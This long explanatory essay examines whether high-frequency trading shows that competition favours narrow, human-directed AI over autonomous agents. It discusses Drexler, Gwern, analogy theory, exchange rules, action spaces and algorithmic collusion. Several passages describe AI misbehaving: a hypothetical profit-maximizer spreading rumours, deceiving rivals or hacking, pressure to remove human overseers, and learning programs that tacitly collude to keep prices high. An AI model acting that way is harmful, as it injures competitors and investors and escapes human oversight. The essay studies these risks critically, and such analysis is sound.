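# Limits of financial markets as an analogy for open-ended competition among AI systems

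## The argument from trading, and how to test an analogy

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies and other financial instruments. The programs set the timing, price and size of each order, following rules that people wrote or a model that people trained. A pension fund may use one to sell a large holding in small pieces over a day, so that the sale does not push the price down. A trading firm may use one to offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher price, keeping the difference. High-frequency trading (HFT) is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. Its programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, too quickly for anyone to look at an order before it goes out.

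Trading of this kind often comes up in debates about where artificial intelligence is heading, including what sort of AI system wins when rivals compete hard. Some writers expect competition among companies and armies to push everyone towards systems that pursue broad aims autonomously, because more limited systems would lose. Trading looks like a counterexample, because rival firms have competed using software for decades, with a great deal of money at stake, and the software has stayed narrow.

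The example depends on the distinction between bounded systems and autonomous goal-directed agents. A *bounded system* works on a specified task, with a specified set of actions and for a specified span of time. An *autonomous goal-directed agent* pursues a broad goal and chooses its own intermediate steps across many kinds of action. Suppose a firm instructs a program to sell 100,000 shares by four o'clock at close to the day's average price. The program may do this better than any human trader, but it is still bounded because its *action space*, the set of moves open to it, consists of orders to the exchange, and its job ends at four. Now suppose the firm instructs another system, which could be equally intelligent, to make as much money as possible. If it is capable, this system might trade, but it might also found a company, lobby a regulator or spread rumours about a competitor, and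 the instruction sets no end point.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument from trading runs as follows.

1. Trading is fiercely competitive. A firm whose programs are slower or less accurate than its rivals' loses money to them.
2. The programs that succeed at trading are bounded systems.
3. So fierce competition need not favour autonomous goal-directed agents.

As a reply to someone who thinks that competition *always* favours such agents, this works, since one clear case refutes a universal claim. But few people who bring up trading want only that much. They want to conclude something about other contests, and for that they need a further premise:

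4. Those other contests resemble trading in whatever respects allow bounded systems to win there.

This premise is the most open to doubt. An exchange publishes its rules and accepts only a few kinds of order. Each firm's *payoff*, what it gains or loses from an outcome, is a sum of money. When prices move too far or too fast, a *circuit breaker* automatically halts trading. American regulators extended this safeguard after the flash crash of 2010. Cyber conflict, war and politics are much closer to *open-ended contests*, in which the rivals can change the rules, the moves, the participants or what counts as winning.

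Premise 2 also needs some care, because the competitors in a market are firms, and a trading firm is itself a broad, money-seeking organisation. Its staff decide which markets to enter, rewrite programs that have stopped making money and negotiate for faster connections. So markets do favour having someone who pursues a broad goal through many kinds of action, and people have filled that role. Trading shows directly that a firm can win with people directing bounded programs. It cannot show that a firm directed by an autonomous agent would lose, because no such agent existed for most of the industry's history.

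A very general system would probably earn more outside trading. If it could foresee demand for a new product, for example, it would often make more by starting a company to sell that product than by trading shares in someone else's. If general agents are scarce in high-frequency trading, that is weak evidence about their value elsewhere.

### Who decides, and how fast

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes a general case for keeping people in charge. Drexler pictures advanced AI as *AI services*, many task-focused systems that people combine and direct, rather than one general agent. He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, and that no single service requires every competence. Meeting a general demand for new services requires a general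 ability to develop them, but AI can provide that ability as another service. He concludes that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents". Using separate services also has an engineering advantage, because developers can test components one at a time and have independent systems look for faults in each other's work.

He discusses trading as part of an argument about competitive pressure, in which he separates *tactical decisions*, which are fast choices within a given plan, from *strategic decisions*, which are slower choices of the plan and its aims. His examples of tactical work are missile guidance and financial trading, where speed and quality favour direct AI control, and he accepts that whoever forgoes that control may lose. He thinks the pressure to hand over strategic decisions is weak. A plan guides action over a long period, so its quality matters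 more than the time saved in choosing it. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. And a strategy that took years to settle can still include very fast responses. For example, planners have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for immediate counterstrikes. If time were very short, a decision-maker could scan a menu of good options and choose by instinct.

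Trading plays a smaller part in Drexler's argument than in the popular one. He cites it as a case where people *do* hand over control. The reassurance comes from his claims about strategy, which the record of automated trading does not test. One of these is a forecast that events requiring superhumanly fast strategic rethinking will be rare, but he offers no data for it. Another difficulty is that a person who chooses among options they cannot judge has authority mostly in name.

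Drexler is also more guarded than some who borrow his example. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of a self-directed general agent, unless someone actively prevents it. His example of an agent with an open-ended goal that would present "particularly difficult problems" is a money-maximizer. A trading system that can only send orders is a tactical tool, but one that can pursue profit by any means is the kind of agent he considers difficult. Both pursue profit, and the first is safe mainly because its means are restricted.

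The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects competition to remove the human. Gwern contrasts a Tool AI, which answers questions and leaves people to approve and carry out any action, with an Agent AI, which acts on its own. The economic part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total delay, and engineers make everything else *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

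1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

This can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Gwern applies the law to HFT. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, then *h* is 0.5, and removing all the other delays at most doubles the speed, a limit that a rival without the overseer doesn't face.

The figure of one half is an illustration that favours the overseer. If a person needs 200 milliseconds to react and the program they work with needs 0.2 milliseconds, the person accounts for 99.9 per cent of the delay. Cutting the program's delay to zero would make the pair 0.1 per cent faster, while removing the person would make it about a thousand times faster. Every increase in the program's speed raises the person's share of the delay. Gwern mentions the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital as a predictable cost, because no HFT firm can keep many people in its loops and stay profitable,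 and losses therefore mount before anyone understands a fault.

People can become a burden by making mistakes as well as by being slow. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human chose among moves that the program suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick, and people are now left largely with preparing openings. This bears on Drexler's menu of options, because chess players had the job of choosing from a menu for a while and then lost it. The same decline may not happen to a general choosing war aims, who has neither the fixed rules nor the undisputed result of chess. Gwern allows that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of many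 systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

The latency arithmetic doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it applies only to a person who must approve each action in real time. A committee that spends a week choosing the year's trading plan doesn't delay any order under that plan. Without the overseer, the program sends orders sooner, but its action space is still the same few kinds of order.

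Gwern's second argument does not depend on speed. An agent can do whatever a tool does by holding back from acting, so it should never do worse than the tool, given enough data to learn when action is unhelpful. Acting also helps with learning, because a system that selects its own training examples or decides how long to spend on a problem gets more from the same data and computing power. That is a good reason to expect more autonomy inside the process of building and running AI systems. It is a weaker reason to expect wider powers over the outside world, and weaker still in a market, where an exchange rejects any message that is not on its list of accepted messages.

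Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a person approves each action with how broad the system's goals and actions are. Gwern's distinction between tools and agents concerns approval, while the distinction between bounded systems and autonomous goal-directed agents mostly concerns breadth. An HFT program is an agent by Gwern's definition and a bounded system by the definition used here. Drexler and Gwern can therefore both be right about trading, because competition ended human approval of individual orders while the programs stayed narrow.

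Someone who works in HFT made nearly this point in an online discussion of Gwern's essay. The practitioner agreed with the essay but did not think its claims were very strong. Restricting AI to giving advice seemed too tight to them, but they saw many options between advice and full autonomy, and a further gap between full autonomy and a system that optimises the whole world for some goal. They thought HFT had some of the most autonomous AI systems then in use, though the systems were not very sophisticated and firms tightly constrained what they could do. The practitioner expected autonomy to grow smoothly as systems proved themselves, and was optimistic that limiting the actions a system can take would make it a good deal safer.

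Another participant answered that the industry was probably a special case, because trading firms can automate everything with narrow AI, while in more complicated fields, such as management, people might be unable to specify the constraints well. These are only two people's judgements in a comment thread. Trading does differ, though, in that the exchange has already written many of the constraints. Anyone who wants to rely on constraints in another field has to explain who will write them and what they will be based on.

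### When a lesson carries over

Philosophers have studied what makes an argument from analogy good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the common form of such arguments. A source domain and a target domain are alike in certain known respects, the source has another feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is trading, the target might be cyber conflict, and the other feature is that bounded systems win.

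Counting similarities does not show how strong such an argument is. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. Similarly, a dozen resemblances between trading and cyber conflict (both are fast, both run on computers, both pit well-funded rivals against each other) support no conclusion until someone shows which of them help bounded systems to win.

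In 1966, Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relations in an analogy. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between the two domains. *Vertical* relations hold between features within one domain, and Hesse required them to be causal. She also ruled out any analogy whose target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. On her view, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

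The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her conditions are a little too strict, partly because what counts as essential depends on the inference someone wants to draw. Paul Bartha's later "articulation model" takes account of this. It begins with the vertical relation, so the person making the argument must first state how the known similarities are connected, in the source, to the feature they want to carry over. Then they must give reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and that no critical difference rules it out. For example, rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only the differences that affect the proof matter to someone who reasons from "the square has the largest area for its perimeter" to "the cube has the largest volume for its surface area".

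None of this amounts to a formula. John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that local facts have to warrant each analogy case by case, and Bartha (2020), discussing Norton's theory, agrees that no universal schema exists. What one can have is a fixed set of questions to put to each claimed lesson from trading:

1. Which feature of the market produces the lesson?
2. Does the other contest have that feature?
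3. If not, does its absence favour autonomous agents or human choice?

A *transfer condition* is a feature that the answer to the second question depends on. The other contest must also have this feature before the lesson from trading can be applied to it. If the feature is missing, trading is not evidence about whether the lesson holds there. The lesson may still be true of that contest for a separate reason, so a missing condition does not show that the opposite is true.

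The third question is needed because a difference between two cases can make a conclusion either more or less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it is a better candidate than present-day Mars because cold is an obstacle to life. Someone who only measured resemblance would rank the two the wrong way round. It is easy to make the same mistake with markets by treating every departure from the trading case as a step towards autonomous agents.

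In trading, competition removes people from individual decisions because the gain goes to whoever reacts first. Missile defence also rewards whoever reacts first, which is why Drexler can pair it with trading, and the lesson applies there too. Reacting first usually brings little advantage in choosing a war aim or a party programme. That favours leaving these choices to people, since a week of deliberation does little harm.

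The lesson that narrow programs are enough to win is harder to apply outside trading. It depends at least partly on the exchange accepting only a short list of instructions for its order book, the running record of unfilled offers to buy and sell, so a program with a wider repertoire has nothing extra to send. An intruder in a computer network faces no such list. This favours autonomous agents, because a system that can devise new moves may beat one that cannot. But it also gives whoever must answer for the damage a reason to keep people in the decision, because nobody can write adequate limits for moves that nobody has thought of. Which effect is stronger depends on facts that we cannot learn from trading, such as how quickly a new move brings an advantage and whether anyone can undo a bad one.

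## How an exchange's fixed rules settle every trade

An exchange's rules specify which messages it accepts and what happens to each one after it arrives. An example with a single order shows how much the second set of rules covers.

### One order from start to finish

An exchange's *matching engine* is the software that receives orders and pairs buyers with sellers by published rules. A typical stock exchange uses *price-time priority*, which means that the order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

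Suppose three sellers have orders waiting in the book for the same stock. Seller A offers 200 shares at $10.01. Seller B, whose order arrived later, offers 300 at the same price, and seller C offers 500 at $10.02. A buyer sends an order for 600 shares at up to $10.02 each. The engine fills it with A's 200 shares, then B's 300, then 100 of C's.

| Seller | Offered | Price | Sold | Seller receives | Left in the book |
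|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | $10.01 | 200 | $2,002 | 0 |
| B | 300 | $10.01 | 300 | $3,003 | 0 |
| C | 500 | $10.02 | 100 | $1,002 | 400 |

The buyer pays $6,007 for 600 shares. At the limit price they would have cost $6,012, and the buyer keeps the $5 difference because the rule text that Nasdaq (2022) filed with its regulator gives any better price to the incoming order. The same text ranks visible orders ahead of hidden ones at the same price. If the buyer's limit had been $10.01, the engine would have filled 500 shares and put the remaining 100 in the book as a buy order, as Nasdaq (2025) describes for unmatched orders.

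So far the buyer and the sellers have only exchanged promises. In the United States, virtually all share trades between brokers then go through two subsidiaries of DTCC, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation. The first, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), does the *clearing*. It confirms the details and becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, as DTCC's *Key Advances in Clearance and Settlement* explains. NSCC now owes A's broker $2,002, and the buyer's broker owes NSCC $6,007. If the buyer's broker fails that afternoon, NSCC still pays A's broker.

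NSCC also nets each firm's trades against one another. If B's broker bought 250 shares of the same stock elsewhere that day, it delivers 50 shares instead of 300. On an average day in 2020, netting reduced $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion of final payments, according to DTCC.

The last step is *settlement*. According to DTCC's outline of a trade, the second subsidiary, the Depository Trust Company, moves the shares electronically from the seller's account to NSCC's and then to the buyer's, while banks move the money. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer", so a seller who later regrets the price cannot take the shares back.

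### What nobody has to argue about

Before the buyer's order arrived, the rules had settled almost everything the four traders could have disputed. They specified the legal moves, since each type of order is "a standardized set of instructions", as the American securities regulator, the SEC (2021), defined it in a notice about Nasdaq's rules. They also determined whose order counts first and, through a clearing house that none of the four controls, who owns what afterwards. The traders cannot change any of this through the messages they send to the engine.

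A trading program can therefore price shares very well without any information about contracts, courts or persuasion. A did not have to convince anyone that it was ahead of B in the queue, and the buyer did not have to check whether C was honest. Institutions had settled both matters in advance, so the program's short list of moves is enough.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder filled a market with "zero-intelligence" traders, which made random bids. When a budget constraint stopped these traders from making loss-making trades, the market captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as it did with human traders. Without the constraint, it did not. This suggests that such rules can do much to make a market efficient, so an orderly, efficient market is poor evidence of clever traders. The result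 applies to the market as a whole, and a random trader would still lose money to a skilled one.

### The rules decide which skills pay

Price-time priority also creates a race. Suppose that before the buyer arrives, news makes the share worth $10.05. All three sellers are then offering their shares too cheaply. They send cancellations, while other firms send orders to buy. The engine handles messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on which message arrives first. A firm that buys all 1,000 shares gains 4 cents on 500 of them and 3 cents on the rest, $35 in total. Traders call this *sniping*, and a firm can do it without knowing anything the sellers don't.

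The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that continuous trading itself causes this race. The prices of closely related instruments move together over minutes but not over milliseconds, so openings for sniping recur all day. Each firm has to spend on speed to avoid losing to the others, but once they all have, none is ahead. Sellers who expect to be sniped ask for higher prices to protect themselves, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Chicago Booth, the business school where Budish teaches, gives the example of a cable that a company reportedly spent $300 million laying through the Allegheny Mountains. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

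Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured such races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. But there are so many races that they estimated the total at stake to be about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

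Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* as a remedy. The exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and clears them at a single price. Suppose two firms each try to snipe the 1,000 cheap shares. Arriving first no longer helps, so each has to outbid the other, which pushes the price to about $10.05. The sellers then get roughly what their shares are worth, even if they were too slow to cancel. In a letter urging the design on the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that firms would have no reason to make their code less robust to gain speed.

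Batching also has a drawback, because no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge cites a study of Taiwan's stock exchange, which replaced frequent batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Prices became more efficient and trading easier in small and medium-sized companies' shares, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. In Europe, regulators found that 99.9 per cent of the orders in periodic auctions took their price from somewhere else, so few new prices formed in these auctions. Which rule is best for investors remains in dispute, but the choice of rule clearly changes which firms do well.

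High-frequency trading (HFT) programs are small and quick partly because continuous trading penalises slow systems. If trades were instead settled in auctions held at long enough intervals, a large model that needed a good fraction of a second to process news would no longer be late. The model would still be a bounded system, but HFT may show only that simple programs beat sophisticated ones under a particular queueing rule.

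### Market rules as the reward for a learning system

A program that learns from its profits will learn whatever the rules make profitable. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that a trading agent's *alignment*, or whether it behaves as people intend, depends partly on the market's core rules for entering, ranking and matching orders. If these rules reward racing, strategic delay or manipulation of the queue, a well-trained agent may learn to do those things, and correcting the agent alone may not be enough.

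The proposed remedy is to write the exchange's core rules as a formal model and prove that they have certain properties. A proof covers every case within the model, whereas simulations only sample what might happen. Some properties follow from the rules alone. For example, one can try to prove that the engine never leaves a buyer at $10.02 and a seller at $10.01 unmatched in the book, or that it always respects priority. Sniping also depends on how traders respond to the rules, and liquidity depends on even more. The proposal comes from a position paper without an experiment, so it doesn't measure how far better rules would improve an agent's behaviour.

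*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Each simulated world has up to 60 contracts on whether a particular dataset will be released within 12 days. Ten participants trade through strong agents, ten use weak agents that mistake repeated reports for new evidence, and ten are slow traders who act in only 30 per cent of the steps. A sponsor chooses between continuous trading and batch auctions, and divides a budget of 400 units among monitoring the news, funding an automated market maker that always offers to trade, and reviewing how contracts should pay out.

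A market scores well when its final prices are closer to the truth than the starting estimates were, and it loses half a point for every contract that pays out wrongly. Chen and colleagues compared two market designs. In the *separate* design, each part is set up for its own aim, so the monitor posts as many reports as it can and the exchange trades continuously to increase volume. In the *joint* design, a computer search picks the combination with the best market score, subject to a limit on the slow traders' average losses. On 40 worlds not used in the tuning, the joint design averaged 4.69, 79 per cent more than the separate design's 2.62, and it scored higher in 37 of them.

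Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the trading rule. Switching from continuous trading to batches raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69 and the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2. Without slow traders in the market, the two rules performed alike. However, Chen and colleagues built the continuous market so that agents always acted before slow traders, and they assumed that an exchange seeking volume would choose continuous trading. The simulation shows that a rule can matter a great deal, but its numbers do not apply to any real market.

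Before running anything, Chen and colleagues wrote down a prediction that evidence from the monitor would replace some of the work of reviewing payouts, so tuning the monitor and the review together would help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. Instead, the gain from tuning them together fell from 3.0 to −0.3. A reviewer who had prepared for the worst case of having no evidence still benefited when evidence was available.

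The 79 per cent figure comes from 40 worlds in which simple hand-written rules controlled the traders, so it has little to do with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In a pilot of six worlds, two versions of Claude, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, read generated news items about 180 contracts and estimated a probability for each day. Batch auctions improved the market score in all six worlds, by 1.09 on average, but the slow traders' profits fell slightly, by 0.83. Claude's estimates were more moderate than those of the hand-written agents, so its principals no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders, who therefore had little need for the protection of batching.

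The pilot also suggests that rules can determine how much people gain from a better agent. When the market paid its monitor only for new evidence, people represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than people represented by Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap was 2.9, less than its margin of error. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the reason.

In the pilot, researchers collected Claude's estimates once and replayed them under every set of rules. This allows a clean comparison between rules, but Claude never saw the rules and so could not adapt to them. The pilot therefore does not test whether a language model learns what a market rewards. Other researchers have found evidence of this kind of learning, for example in pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

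*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language-model agents under different rules in simulated job markets and school admissions. Central matching by fixed rules generally gave more stable and efficient results than letting the agents negotiate freely. But one procedure under which, in theory, lying can never benefit an agent did not always produce more honest answers than another that lacks this guarantee.

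### When the rules are a prize

Competitors have a reason to fight over rules that decide who does well, and trading firms and exchanges do so. The SEC (2017) approved a Nasdaq proposal to put certain orders from small investors ahead of other orders at the same price. If B's order had qualified and a buyer had asked for 300 shares at $10.01, B would have sold all 300 under the new rule, even though A came first. Under the old rule, A would have sold 200 and B 100. IEX, a rival exchange that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds to make speed matter less, wrote a letter about the proposal, according to an SEC (2017) notice.

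Traders can also leave for rules they prefer. Chen and colleagues report that the continuous order book's share of trading in large companies on Euronext Amsterdam, excluding firms trading on their own account, fell from 65 per cent to under 45 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The business moved to the daily closing auction.

Trading is a closed contest at the level of the order but a partly open one at the level of the firm, because competitors can influence market rules and their trading programs cannot. People at the exchanges argued over the Nasdaq change for months, in public letters, before a regulator who was not trading. The matching engine kept ranking every order in the old way until the change took effect. Nasdaq's plan for a night session also went through several published amendments, and the SEC notice on it lists which kinds of order the exchange will refuse at night. Software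 does choose among venues for individual orders, but only from a list that people gave it.

In an open-ended contest, participants can try to change the rules as well as win under them. If B could make the engine rank orders by size instead of time while waiting in the queue, or if A could refuse to deliver after seeing the price rise to $10.05, skill at pricing shares would no longer be enough to win. B's change would also be worth more than any single sale, since it would put B ahead of smaller orders every day afterwards. Something like this already happens on some blockchains, where whoever assembles the next batch of transactions also decides their order. In politics, parties contest the electoral rules as well as the election.

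Whether the ability to change rules favours autonomous agents depends on how those rules are changed. An intruder who gains an administrator's rights on a computer network can rewrite what other users are allowed to do without anyone's agreement. A system that can act on the rules there has a real advantage over one that only works within them. A treaty or a statute changes only when the people with the authority to change it agree. That usually takes months, however fast the software is, and it keeps people in the process. The need for their consent is only a partial protection, because an AI system that is good at persuasion could help its owner win it.

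Without a clearing house or other institution to make a result final, the winner has to keep defending it by guarding, bargaining and threatening, which takes a wider range of actions than trading does. But rivals are more likely to rely on a promise from a government or company that they can hold to it, which gives people a reason to keep making the commitments themselves.

Inverso and colleagues propose better core rules, a remedy that is also harder to use outside markets. Such rules can steer every agent in a market at once because a non-competitor controls them. Where everyone who could write the rules is also competing, people have to build limits into each system separately or negotiate them with their rivals.

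## What a trading program is able to do

The list of messages that an exchange accepts is short enough to go through from beginning to end.

### The list of messages

Nasdaq's *OUCH 5.0 Order Entry Specification* (2023) describes a connection for firms that need the most speed. A program on this connection can send eight types of message.

| Message | What it does |
|---|---|
| Enter order | Places a new order for fewer than 1,000,000 shares |
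| Replace order | Swaps a waiting order for a new one, which loses the old one's place in the queue |
| Modify order | Shrinks an order or changes the type of sale, usually keeping its place |
| Cancel order | Removes an order or reduces its size |
| Mass cancel | Removes many of a firm's orders at once |
| Disable order entry | Blocks new orders from the firm on that account |
| Enable order entry | Lifts the block |
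| Account query | Asks for the next available reference number |

The buyer who wanted 600 shares at up to $10.02 would send an "enter order" message. It would contain a code for buying, the number 600, the stock's symbol and the price, written as 100200 because the last four digits come after the decimal point. For most of the other fields, the program picks from a fixed set of codes. There are five codes for how long the order lasts, three for how it appears to other traders and four for the firm's role (such as trading for a client or for itself). Another eight determine whether the order joins continuous trading or an auction, such as the one at the close. There are also 18 optional settings. The field closest to free text is a 14-character label that identifies the customer's order.

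These messages make up the program's action space. In a state *s*, which includes the orders the program already has waiting, it can choose from

A(*s*) = N ∪ R(*s*) ∪ C(*s*) ∪ {wait}.

N is the set of possible new orders, each a combination of side, quantity, stock, price and settings. R(*s*) contains the ways to replace or modify a waiting order, and C(*s*) contains the ways to cancel one. Both depend on *s* because a program can only change its own firm's orders. The last three messages in the table are administrative and can be left out.

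This action space is large but narrow. Even with prices in whole cents and no optional settings, the fields allow about 77 quadrillion different new orders for a single stock, though Nasdaq would reject many of them. The space is narrow because all of these orders just put an entry in one database. Even a program that chose among them with superhuman skill could not telephone a journalist, for example.

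### Contests without a list

In an open-ended contest, nobody can write down A(*s*) in advance. Suppose two companies are competing for a large government contract. Each can improve its bid, bring in a partner, mislead its rival about its price, or break into the computer that stores the bids. It may also think of something neither company has tried before. A successful move often makes others possible. The partner brings staff and licences, and the break-in lets the company read the rival's offer. On the exchange, by contrast, the set N stays the same no matter how many orders a program places.

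Because of this difference, restricting an AI system puts a company at a greater disadvantage than restricting a trading program does. In the order book, a firm loses nothing by running a program that can only send orders, but a company that forbids its AI system to approach partners gives up a move that its rival may keep. This creates pressure to use autonomous agents with wide powers, which firms in high-frequency trading have never faced at the level of individual orders.

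But some of the extra moves are slow. An agent that writes to a possible partner may wait a day for an answer. If a manager spends ten minutes checking the letter first, that adds less than 1 per cent to the delay, so removing the manager saves almost no time. Recruiting and negotiating with allies therefore leave time for human approval that sending orders does not. Breaking into a computer leaves much less, because the intruder doesn't have to wait for a reply.

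### Limits around the program and limits inside it

A trading program might never found a company because its environment prevents it (an *environmental limit*) or because it lacks the ability or inclination to do so (an *internal limit*).

Two thought experiments separate the limits set by a trading program's environment from those within the program itself. In the first, a far more capable system replaces the program but has only the same connections. The environment rules out anything the new system still cannot do. In the second, the original program gets an email account, a web browser and a company credit card. If there are things it still doesn't do, the limit is in the program.

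A conventional HFT program would do nothing with the credit card. Its code turns market data into orders and contains nothing that could represent a company or a plan to start one. In one online discussion of AI agents, a participant described such programs as agents that have profit as a goal but are too stupid to count for much, since they never evaluate whether to become an entrepreneur. In a separate discussion about whether algorithmic trading is a likely place for AI to become dangerous, a commenter pointed out that a trading system cannot found a company. A trading system confined to the order book could affect the outside world only by moving prices in ways that people would notice and respond to, which would require a very good model of those people.

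Both remarks are right. Narrow programs were good enough to win in the order book because of the exchange's list, and they did nothing elsewhere because they lacked other abilities. For most of the industry's history both limits were present, so we can't tell from the trading record whether the list alone would have contained a more capable system. An exchange checks only what it receives, and it has no control over what else a firm connects its software to.

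The fast program may also be only part of the system. In the discussion of algorithmic trading, someone else suggested running machine learning slowly in the background to tune the trading algorithms or eventually design them from scratch. The algorithms would still only send orders. The system that designed them would have a different action space because it outputs software, and its owner rather than the exchange would have to decide what that software may do.

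Environmental limits are easier to check than internal ones, since an engineer can list a system's connections and permissions. They also continue to work when someone installs a better model. An internal limit due to missing ability disappears once the system gains that ability, and one due to training or instructions is only as reliable as the training. Anyone applying the lesson of high-frequency trading to a capable system in another field therefore has to show that the environmental limits exist there.

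### Harm from permitted orders

Even a very short list of actions doesn't guarantee a harmless result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave their programs a much shorter list than Nasdaq's. In their simulation, two firms sell competing products, and in every round each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the price that would maximise the firms' joint profits. The programs start with no information about the market, cannot communicate and store only the two prices from the previous round.

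They learn by *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial and error. A program keeps a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*), where each entry is the long-run profit it expects from charging price *a* after the pair of prices *s*. There are 225 possible pairs and 15 choices, so the table has 3,375 cells. After each round, the program updates one of them:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(*s*′)].

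Here *s*′ is the latest pair of prices, δ is the weight given to future profits, and α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The program starts by choosing at random. Over time it experiments less and picks the price with the highest estimate more often.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is that of a perfect cartel. Across the 1,000 sessions of their main experiment, the programs averaged 85 per cent. With three firms the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

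To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly and missed a chance to undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response. For example, if both had settled on a price of 1.78, the second program went down to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. The two then raised their prices gradually, and the episode was usually over in five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

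The programs learned slowly, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Frick showed in 2026 that more modern learning methods can reach prices above the competitive level after much shorter training, so slow learning is now a weaker reason to think the result might be harmless in practice.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran a similar experiment in a simulated financial market. Two programs receive an asset's true value, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. Other investors trade without this information, some of them at random. A market maker sees the programs' orders and the random orders only as a single total and sets the price from it, so when one program buys, the price rises for both.

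A hypothetical example shows why the programs gain from restraint. Suppose the asset is worth $1.20 more than its usual price, each share bought raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and random orders cancel out.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit for each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | $0.80 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 300 each | $0.60 | $180 |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 and $135 |

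Both do better if both hold back, but each could do better still by buying more while the other holds back. Two people in this position would want an enforceable agreement. The programs had no way to make one, but when there was little random trading, their profits still settled about 75 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level.

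They did this by learning to treat the price as a signal. If the last price was close to what it would be when both held back, both kept holding back. If it was too far off, both traded aggressively in the next round, which cut everyone's profits, and were already easing off by the round after. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding artificial disturbances to the random orders. A disturbance equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's average order had no effect, while disturbances of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all triggered about the same response. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

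Heavy random trading ought to prevent programs from colluding by punishing price deviations, because the price then reveals little about what the other program did. The programs still made more than competitive profits, but for a different reason. If a program tries a large order and the random trades happen to go against it, it records a big loss and stops placing orders of that size, so it gets no further results to correct its estimate. After a lucky result, it tries the same order again, and later results correct the estimate. Large orders are the most exposed to random swings, so both programs end up trading too cautiously, and their joint caution keeps profits high. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

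More random trading makes punishment harder to sustain, but it increases the learning error, so a regulator who tried to disrupt one of these mechanisms could strengthen the other.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the paper's own abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Economists use the word differently. For Calvano and colleagues, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices high. By that standard, the programs that punish deviations are colluding, while the overcautious ones are just making the same mistake at the same time. Other investors are worse off either way, because prices carry less information and trading becomes more expensive.

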